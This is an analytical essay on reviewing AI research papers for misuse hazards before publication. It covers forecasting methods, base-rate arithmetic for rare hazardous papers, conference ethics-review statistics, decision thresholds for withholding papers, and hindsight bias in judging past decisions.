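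Several interviewees relied on institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. These boards protect a study's participants, and US rules bar the boards from considering wider effects on society. Others thought good intentions made harm unlikely. One language researcher reasoned that anybody who wanted to mass-produce fake news would probably use a different model. Many interviewees thought their work was too early to cause serious harm, but none could say at what stage it would need checking.

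The researchers tended to discover problems after showing their work to other people. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another released a demonstration and was surprised when the public sent it more than a million adversarial examples. Junior researchers often depended on their supervisors to spot dangers, and one supervisor had rejected a project because of its possible negative uses.

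The sample was small and included only people whose applied research could lead to systems for the public. Researchers who study general methods may look for harm even less. The interviews also covered all unintended consequences, including effects on privacy and fairness, not just deliberate misuse.

These accounts make the impact statements harder to interpret, because authors who don't mention a danger may have been unable to foresee it, or may never have tried, like the team that built the drug-design software. Better questions can help only those who never tried.

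### Ways to improve the forecasts

Hazard reviews already use written questions and expert panels. We found no published trial that measured whether either makes these reviews more accurate, or that tested scored forecasts or language models on the task. The evidence for all four methods comes from other subjects.

#### Structured questions

In structured elicitation, each expert independently answers a fixed set of narrow questions, gives reasons, and may revise the answers after seeing what the others wrote. In a hazard review, experts could give a separate probability for each of the six conditions for misuse. This would show where they disagree. For example, two reviewers who both put the overall risk at 1% might disagree widely about whether the method will work on larger models.

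The NeurIPS data slightly supports asking reviewers directly about the outcome of interest. Among accepted papers, reviewers' answers about major impact predicted citations better than their quality scores did, although the difference could partly be chance. The broader impact requirement, however, shows that researchers asked about impact can write many pages without making a prediction that can be checked.

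#### Combining several judgements

Averaging several opinions cancels some individual errors. In a simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, committees with more reviewers per paper chose more consistently, though each additional reviewer helped less than the last. But a larger panel is more accurate only if its members have some skill and don't all make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority, and if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' test, voting did not improve the experts' accuracy.

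The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended a diverse body of reviewers because people from different backgrounds are less likely to share the same blind spots. It also suggested stricter requirements for papers that reviewers consider riskier. This works only if the initial risk rating is right, and the institute acknowledged that a model could be wrongly classed as low risk.

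#### Scored track records

Forecasters learn more from their mistakes if they write down probabilities and check them later. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score much more than cautious ones. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

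AI forecasters have begun to check their predictions against outcomes routinely. The AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed their answers afterwards. Hazard reviewers would have to wait much longer to learn whether a paper had enabled misuse, and might never find out. They could instead record predictions about the steps that come before misuse. In September 2022, a reviewer of prompt injection could have estimated the chance that a major company would connect a language model to its users' email within two years. The outcome would have been known in time to show whether the reviewer was underestimating the pace of the field. A good record on such questions still wouldn't prove that the reviewer could predict what criminals would do.

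#### Language models as forecasters

Language models can already forecast ordinary events fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested them on 464 questions from Metaculus. Their Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench leaderboard. By October 2025, language models had overtaken the public but not the best human forecasters.

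Language models needed special training to predict research results. With the same access to older papers, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of Wen and colleagues' pairs right before training and 77% after it. The untrained figure may understate the model's ability, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

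Both projects could draw on thousands of past experiments with a clear winner. Nobody has a comparable collection of papers labelled by whether attackers later used them, and a language model tested on old papers may already have had the outcomes in its training data. Hazard reviewers would also want to know why a model flagged a paper as dangerous. Wen and colleagues trained the successful version of their model only on which idea had won. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%.

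## What does the rarity of hazardous papers do to a review?

Because hazardous papers are rare, a reviewer could forecast misuse far better than the experts in these tests and still be wrong about nearly every paper they flag. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Even an accurate test can give more false alarms than real cases, because almost everyone tested is healthy.

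Four quantities describe how well a screening test or a hazard review works:

- The base rate is the share of all reviewed papers that are in fact hazardous.
- Sensitivity is the share of hazardous papers that a review flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless papers that a review lets through.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged papers that are in fact hazardous.

### A worked example

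Suppose that 10 of 10,000 papers are hazardous, a base rate of 0.1%. A review with 80% sensitivity flags 8 of the 10. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless papers, or about 500. Only 8 of roughly 508 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 1.6%. With 99.5% specificity, false alarms fall to about 50 and the positive predictive value rises to about 14%, but about six in seven flags are still wrong.

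The review still helps distinguish hazardous papers from harmless ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a paper is hazardous by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999. About one in 4,750 cleared papers is hazardous, so a flagged paper is about 75 times as likely to be hazardous as a cleared one.

These inputs are all invented, because nobody knows how many AI papers are hazardous or how accurate any hazard review is. The table shows how much the positive predictive value depends on the base rate when sensitivity stays at 80%.

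| Hazardous papers | 95% specificity | 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

A reviewer who raises specificity from 95% to 99.5% just by flagging fewer papers will also miss more hazardous ones. Psychologists often model such decisions with two overlapping bell curves, which show how suspicious harmless and hazardous papers look, and a cut-off above which the reviewer flags a paper. If the curves are equally wide, a reviewer who starts at 80% sensitivity and raises the cut-off to reach 99.5% specificity will catch only 46% of the hazards. The positive predictive value then rises to 8.5%, rather than the 14% it would reach if sensitivity stayed at 80%. To raise specificity without missing more hazards, the reviewer needs more information or better judgement.

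A second review of the flagged papers also helps. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes the *Journal of Virology*, uses software to search manuscripts for worrying terms, such as the names of dangerous pathogens, and has people assess the manuscripts with a set of questions. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study*, the editor-in-chief then examines anything flagged, sometimes with a committee. In the example, suppose a second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. About 6 hazardous and 25 harmless papers would remain flagged, for a positive predictive value of 20%, but overall sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%. Two colleagues reading the same manuscript are likely to share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

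### What real flag rates show

NeurIPS asks its technical reviewers to flag papers that need a separate ethics review. In 2023, reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8%. In 2024, the latest year with a published count, they flagged 958 of 17,491, or 5.5%, according to NeurIPS (2024). The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,575 submissions and 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flags, and the conference does not publicly label flagged submissions, according to NeurIPS (2026).

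Few of these flags were about misuse. In NeurIPS's (2023) breakdown, the most common concern in the main part of the conference was discrimination, bias and fairness, with 122 papers. The closest category to misuse, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", had 76, or 0.6% of the 12,345 main submissions. That category is broader than misuse, since the organisers had given human rights concerns as their example of it the year before.

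Many flags were also false alarms. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference came without a specified concern. The organisers read those 115 and found no apparent problem in 103, so just under a quarter of all the flags seem to have been unnecessary. Among papers presenting datasets and benchmarks, the ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of 81, and judged four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

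The organisers also searched for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", which had been signs of difficult papers in the past, to find problems that the technical reviewers had missed. This method can find new papers that raise familiar concerns, but it would probably have missed a paper on scaling laws.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of the main conferences on language technology, records its ethics reviews in *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. The figures below come from that record, which does not give the number of submissions.

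| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers reviewed | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 10 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 4 (recommended) |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 0 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 4 |

These reviews cover issues ranging from data privacy to the pay of research assistants. But ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes in 2024, along with how researchers collected text and whether a language model suited its intended use.

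When hazardous papers are rare, a review's flag rate is a poor estimate of how many there are, because most flags are false alarms. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a review of 10,000 papers would flag about 500 if none were hazardous, 508 if 10 were, and 575 if 100 were.

Biology journals have screened for security risks longer, but the available figures count journals rather than papers. Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. Some journals may have handled such papers without counting them, since one editor had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term.

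Journals hardly ever reject a paper on biosecurity grounds, as *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* notes. Editors and advisers approved even the best-known disputed papers, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. Rejections may be rare because hazardous papers are very rare, or because editors recognize the danger and decide that publication is worth the risk. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that few institutions explained publicly how they made such assessments, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

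### When a wrong flag is worth its cost

A review can be useful even if its positive predictive value is low. People accept many false fire alarms because a real fire is much worse than an unnecessary evacuation. The same reasoning gives a rule for when to hold a paper.

Let p be the probability that the paper is hazardous, H the cost of a missed hazard and C the cost of a needless hold. Releasing the paper has an expected cost of p × H, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Holding is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

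p > C / (C + H)

If H is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Each flagged paper in the example has a 1.6% chance of being hazardous, which is about sixteen times the threshold. The organisation should therefore hold all 508, even though 500 of them are harmless.

Releasing all 10,000 papers would cause a loss of 10,000C, because each of the 10 hazards causes a loss of 1,000C. Withholding all of them would cause a loss of 9,990C. Holding only the flagged papers would reduce the loss to about 2,500C, with 500C from needless holds and 2,000C from the two missed hazards. A review that is wrong on 98% of its flags therefore avoids three-quarters of the loss from either releasing or withholding everything.

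This conclusion depends on H, which is as much a guess as the base rate. The next table shows the comparison for other values of H, using the example's probabilities of 1.6% for a flagged paper and 0.02% for a cleared one.

| Cost of a missed hazard | Threshold for holding | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10C | 9% | Release everything |
| 100C | 1% | Hold flagged papers |
| 1,000C | 0.1% | Hold flagged papers |
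| 10,000C | 0.01% | Hold everything |

The review changes the decision only if H is between about 62 and 4,750 times C. Below that range even a flagged paper is worth releasing, and above it even a cleared paper is worth withholding. Reviewers' estimates of H could easily differ by more than the range spans. One reviewer may be thinking of a wave of spam and another of an attack on a hospital, and neither can look up how much harm a typical misuse of a basic result does. Someone who can assume any amount of harm can also justify holding any paper. If H is a million times C, for example, the rule is to hold a paper with two chances in a million of being hazardous.

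H should also include only the harm that the hold would prevent. If a hold would prevent only a tenth of the harm because another group is about to publish the same result, H falls from 1,000C to 100C and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. C is also smaller for some precautions than for others. ACL's ethics committee chairs recommended in 2024 that researchers who discover a weakness in a company's language model tell the company before publication, to give it a chance to fix the problem. This usually burdens the researchers far less than withholding the paper, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm.

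### Withholding by default

One response to the difficulty of picking out rare hazards is to withhold everything unless there is a good reason to publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, adopted this policy in 2018 for most of its research. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release results only if its staff explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

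Soares worried less about individual attackers than about giving other researchers ideas for building more powerful AI. He thought MIRI's work might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest and smallest values an answer could have. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so work like that would be safe to share. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to developing programs that can. MIRI could not tell beforehand which comparison would fit, and Soares thought it might take years to find out where an insight led. He wrote that many of MIRI's ideas were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

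The policy was also meant to let MIRI's researchers explore ideas first and consider publication later. They had noticed that they avoided certain ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether these would be safe to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This evidence is weak, since it consists of a small group's impressions of its own work, but it suggests that researchers who expect a review may change what they study, a drawback that the formula leaves out.

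Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI, which would find it harder to recruit researchers, collaborate with outsiders, get feedback and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. He was less troubled by the loss to other scientists because hardly any machine-learning researchers used MIRI's published theories, so he thought C was low. C would be much higher for a laboratory whose methods thousands of people build on.

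In the example, withholding every paper catches two more hazards than withholding only the flagged ones, but adds about 9,490 needless holds. That is about 4,750 needless holds for each extra hazard caught, which is hard to justify unless a missed hazard would be catastrophic. Soares believed that advanced AI was likely to cause such catastrophes, so withholding everything was consistent with his view of H. Someone who expects a typical missed hazard to cause fraud or embarrassment would not accept that trade-off.

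### The case for openness

Supporters of open publication can argue that these calculations set C too low. Chinese researchers quickly shared the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* credits the fast exchange of findings with much of the scientific progress that followed. A reviewer who looked only for misuse could have argued for delaying the genome's release, which would have done substantial harm.

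Needless holds would also affect some kinds of research more than others. A paper about how to attack a language model looks more suspicious than one about translation, but it may also be more useful to people defending language models. If reviewers mostly flag such papers, the average C for a flagged paper will be higher than for papers in general. At a positive predictive value of 1.6%, the review would hold up about 62 harmless papers for each hazardous one, and many of those harmless papers could be defensive research.

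A 1985 directive from the Reagan administration left only two choices for fundamental research, free publication or classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical for the disputed bird flu experiments, which scientists had done outside any classified setting, and that the policy did not allow redaction. Editors of such papers "almost always opted for full publication", usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions. Their choices partly reflect a lack of alternatives, so they are poor evidence that the papers were harmless. AI companies can redact or withhold their own research, so a lack of alternatives would not justify publishing it.

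Luccioni and colleagues also preferred to teach researchers about ethical harms and dual uses rather than penalise them. Teaching suits a conference where many flags were mistaken and authors could fix most of the real problems. NeurIPS had likewise found in 2021 that most issues raised in its ethics reviews were not serious enough to prevent publication. Teaching helps less when a method is dangerous no matter how carefully its authors describe it.

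Both sides could settle part of the argument with evidence about how often published methods lead to misuse and how much harm delaying publication does, but reviews provide very little of that evidence.

### Why reviewers learn slowly

At the base rate in the example, a laboratory that writes 200 papers a year would produce one hazardous paper every five years on average, with a 37% chance of producing none in a given five-year period. A review with 95% specificity would raise about ten false alarms a year, so over five years a reviewer might handle 50 false alarms and one correct flag.

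Ten years without an incident would also be only modest evidence that the review works, even if every missed hazard came to light. With 80% sensitivity, the laboratory would have a 67% chance of publishing no hazardous papers in that time. With no review at all, it would still have a 14% chance. Measuring sensitivity directly would take far longer. The laboratory would need a century to encounter 20 hazardous papers, and even then the estimate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

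Organisations could learn faster by pooling their records. If one in 1,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 was hazardous, there were about 22 of them. But laboratories would have to share details of the papers they most want to keep private.

Reviewers also learn the outcomes late. A reviewer who approved a paper on adversarial examples in 2013, when hardly any systems were worth attacking, could have kept approving similar papers for years without learning whether this was a mistake. By the time a method causes harm, so many later papers and programs may have built on it that nobody connects the harm with the decision to approve the original paper.

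Reviewers never learn whether a paper they withheld would have been misused, just as the NIH never learns what a grant it turned down would have produced. A judge who grants bail can find out whether the defendant commits another crime, but never learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. In a hazard review, most of the suspected hazards are among the cases whose outcomes remain unknown.

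Suppose one organisation has 10 hazardous papers among 10,000, and its review holds back 8 of them along with about 500 harmless ones. A second organisation also has 10,000 papers, but only two are hazardous, and it holds back a random 5%. After some years, each will probably have released about 9,500 papers and found that about two of them caused harm. Their records look the same, even though the first review prevented harm from eight papers and the second probably prevented none.

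There are a few partial remedies. If another team publishes a result that a laboratory withheld, the laboratory can see what happens once it is public. Trusted experts could try in private to turn a withheld method into a working attack, although this tests only whether misuse is possible, not whether anyone would attempt it. A laboratory could also release a random sample of its flagged papers and watch what happened, but only if it were sure that none of them could do serious damage.

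### Searchers who miss rare targets

Rarity may also make reviewers less attentive. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for a target among other objects in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Radiologists had already raised a similar concern, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues as the first specialists in visual cognition to explore it.

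The effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience does not remove it. Both groups look for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of targets in airport baggage well below 1%. Radiologists miss up to 30% of targets in some studies, and baggage screeners up to 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Some of these misses have causes other than rarity, such as images that are hard to read.

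People who rarely find a target become less willing to report one. This is the same shift in the cut-off that reduced sensitivity from 80% to 46% in the earlier calculation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they give fewer false alarms but also catch fewer real targets. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there, and studies of eye movements show that they look directly at fewer objects.

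The fourfold increase may not apply to hazard reviewers, who can spend days on a manuscript, ask the authors questions and consult colleagues, while someone screening X-rays only glances at each one. But a reviewer who has raised 50 flags in five years and been wrong nearly every time has an obvious reason to raise fewer. Organisations should therefore be careful with tests in which half of the sample papers are hazardous, because a reviewer who misses 20% of the hazards in such a test might miss more in ordinary work. If the miss rate quadrupled to 80%, the review would catch only 2 of the 10 hazards in the example instead of 8.

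Researchers have found the effect difficult to reduce. In a later series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was interrupting the ordinary search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. A laboratory could imitate this by giving its reviewers regular practice on old papers with known outcomes, mixed with harmless ones. But the searchers also raised more false alarms afterwards, and in a hazard review each false alarm could hold back a harmless paper.

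## How does hindsight distort judgements of past reviews?

Reviewers who practise on old papers, or look back at their own decisions, usually know how things turned out. This can mislead them through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it, and outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its outcome. Psychologists have studied both for decades, in judgements about wars, medical operations and floods rather than AI papers.

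### Knowing how a war ended

In the classic experiments on hindsight bias, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff asked students in Israel to read a 150-word account of an event they probably didn't know, such as the war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then estimated the chances of four possible endings. One group received no ending, while four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as true, although it was false for three of the groups.

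| Ending of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate when told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported ending seemed more likely in every one. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The largest, 23.4 points, was for the British victory.

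The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a statement that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.8 among those who read that the British won and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. Knowing what happened later may also change which facts seem important in old AI papers. Kaplan and colleagues' remark that smooth improvements might hide changes in capability now looks like the most important sentence in their scaling laws paper, but a reviewer in 2020 had much less reason to single it out.

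Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who hadn't known the outcome answered, and they overestimated by a similar amount. An investigator judging what a reviewer should have foreseen faces much the same task.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

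Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The 2021 study, which had 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore the ending.

### A flood that most people would have risked

Hindsight can make people condemn a decision that they would probably have made themselves. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator to watch the river through the winter and raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the water. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. The students were told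 to apply this threshold.

Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and six of them (24%) chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 29 of them (57%) found the city liable for not hiring the operator.

Courts are supposed to prevent this. In many countries, the law allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted (Roese and Vohs, 2012, *Hindsight Bias*). The students at the trial were told to judge in the same way, and they saw the same written exhibits as those at the planning meeting. So giving investigators the documents that a reviewer had at the time may not be enough to make them judge as they would have then.

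The experiment doesn't show which group judged the risk correctly. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or 8%, which suggests a risk below the threshold, but nobody had experience with the new bridge. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate events that have not happened yet. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. The participants were students who decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate together.

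### Good decisions with bad results

People also judge a decision by its result when they know the exact odds, which students in the flood experiment had to estimate. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result added 0.70 to the rating.

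Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether a decision's result should affect their rating of it. Seven said it shouldn't, but those seven still rated the successful decisions higher.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People who read of a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who read of a failure, depending on who had made the decision. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the success group would give a higher rating than a random person from the failure group 71% to 78% of the time. Even among people who thought the outcome should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

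Baron and Hershey also found that people judge cautious choices by how the riskier option would have turned out. In one scenario, a man took $200 instead of an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 when it would have won. A reviewer who holds back a paper may likewise be judged more harshly if another team publishes a similar result and nothing bad follows.

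### When an outcome is fair evidence

Considering the outcome when judging a decision isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that when the person judging has little else to go on, the outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. It can also improve estimates for similar decisions in future. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have not treated outcomes systematically as evidence about the quality of a decision and handle them inconsistently.

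The earlier screening example shows how strong this evidence can be. About one in 4,750 of the papers that the review cleared was hazardous. If the review were useless, the figure would be one in 1,000. An outsider who thought the review equally likely to be useless or to work as in the example, and then learned that a randomly chosen cleared paper had proved hazardous, should raise their estimate of the chance that it was useless from 50% to about 83%. If they had started at 10%, their estimate should rise to only about 35%.

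Such an outsider knows nothing about how the organisation reached its decision. Someone who can read the reviewer's notes should judge the decision mainly by whether the reasoning was sound, and give the outcome much less weight.

### How large is hindsight bias?

Hindsight bias is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), described the effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. For two groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the later estimate. The earlier analysis also found that the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task, and that general-knowledge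 questions could produce an unusually large effect.

A modest shift in estimated probability can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. If estimates of a risk follow a bell curve and 24% of people put it above the threshold for taking a precaution, raising every estimate by 0.39 standard deviations would increase that share to 38%. The rise to 57% in the flood experiment would require a shift of about 0.88 standard deviations, so either hindsight had an unusually strong effect in that experiment or something else, such as the trial setting, also contributed.

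Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Knew It All Along…Didn’t I?’*, a summary of their work, describes these as levels that build on one another:

- Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier opinion. A reviewer who had mild doubts about a paper may later remember warning colleagues about it.
- Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Someone who has seen GPT-3 and its successors may forget how many researchers once doubted that much larger models would be worth the money.
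- Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself. An investigator may then think that a competent reviewer would have predicted it too.

Hindsight bias arises partly because people look for a coherent story and then mistake the ease of understanding it for evidence that the outcome was likely. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which can hide the wrong turns someone might have taken from the entrance.

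### Reckless releases and foolish holds

Hindsight can make a decision to publish or withhold research look wrong, but the outcome doesn't settle whether the decision was sensible. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is easy to mock as foolish because the company saw no strong evidence of misuse. People who have seen what larger models can do can just as easily condemn the publication of the scaling laws paper as reckless.

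An organisation with a sound policy should expect most of its holds to look foolish in hindsight. In the screening example, holding only the flagged papers could be the least harmful policy even though more than 98% of those holds were needless. The same policy would occasionally release a hazardous paper, making the organisation look reckless.

The prospect of blame can change how people behave. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that if courts consistently overestimate how foreseeable accidents were, companies will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Hazard reviewers could also become too cautious if they expect blame for every hazard they miss but rarely hear when they have held a paper needlessly. Public ridicule of a cautious decision, as happened with GPT-2, could make them less cautious.

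### The Transformer paper

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. One of them told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The researcher was referring to *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

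The reported reasons for the new restrictions were largely commercial, although the remark, out of context, sounds like an admission that the 2017 release was dangerous. Former researchers said that the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither the remark nor these reasons show that a reviewer could have foreseen misuse in 2017.

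The commercial regret may also partly reflect hindsight. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that ChatGPT, which uses a transformer, took Google by surprise and led the company to declare a "code red". This makes the decision to publish look like an expensive mistake. But Google had also used the design, in a language model it added to its search engine in 2019. Judging whether publishing was a bad business decision requires knowing what Google expected in 2017 and how soon other researchers would have found a similar design.

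### The papers nobody remembers

People who debate hazard reviews usually discuss the same few papers, chosen because of what followed them. Similar papers that had no notable consequences rarely come up. A history of AI, for example, would probably mention the transformer but leave out most of the minor improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Studying only the papers that were later misused can make a weak warning sign look reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 papers on general methods appear in one year and five later help attackers. All five reported results that improved steadily as models grew, but so did 300 of the other 995. Someone who studies only the five will find the warning sign every time. A reviewer who held back every paper with that sign would hold back 305, 300 of them (98%) needlessly.

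Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on how the same problem applies to the attack on Pearl Harbor. American analysts had received warning signals, but these were hard to tell from irrelevant ones until after the attack.

The decisions that people investigate are also an unusual sample. Baron and Hershey observe that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. If AI organisations likewise investigate only the releases that caused harm, they will collect examples of bad luck as well as poor judgement, and will have no successful decisions to compare them with.

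### How to test past foresight fairly

A fair test would compare papers that led to misuse with papers that looked similar when they were new. For each paper that attackers later used, researchers could choose another from the same year, with a similar topic, kind of result and type of release. They would have to match the papers on facts available at the time. Total citations today, for instance, would be unsuitable because they partly reflect what happened after publication.

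Judges would then read each manuscript along with documents written before its release, such as reviewers' comments, the authors' plans and forum discussions. These must be the original versions, not later revisions such as the current text of Gwern's essay on scaling.

The judges must also not know the outcome, which is the hardest condition to meet. Almost any AI specialist would recognize the paper that introduced the transformer. Researchers could use less famous papers, remove names and ask judges afterwards which papers they had recognized. Judges from outside the field would recognize fewer papers, but might lack the expertise to see a danger. Researchers could also tell some judges a randomly chosen outcome, real or invented, as Fischhoff did with his students. Comparing their answers with those of judges who were told no outcome would show how much hindsight affects judgements of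 AI research.

If judges picked the hazardous paper from each pair 60% of the time, the test would need about 190 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. If they were right 70% of the time, about 47 pairs would be enough. Finding even 47 basic AI papers with a well-documented link to misuse could be difficult. Even if the judges did well, most flags in a real review could still be wrong, because hazardous papers would be much rarer there than in the test.

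### Why language models are poor judges of old papers

A language model could judge thousands of old papers more quickly and cheaply than people could, but its training data probably includes later papers, news reports and arguments about what the research led to. A model trained in 2026 has almost certainly processed a great deal of text about the effects of the transformer, and telling it to judge the transformer paper as if it were still 2017 does not remove that information.

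Testing a model on past papers can involve leakage, which means that information about the answers gets into a test that is supposed to exclude it. Suppose a model can predict whether a new paper will prove hazardous with 55% accuracy, but its training data includes the outcomes of 40% of the papers in the test. If it answers all of those correctly, its overall score will be 73% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55). Removing names won't solve this if the model can still recognize the method. The problem is probably worst for famous papers, because people have written the most about their effects.

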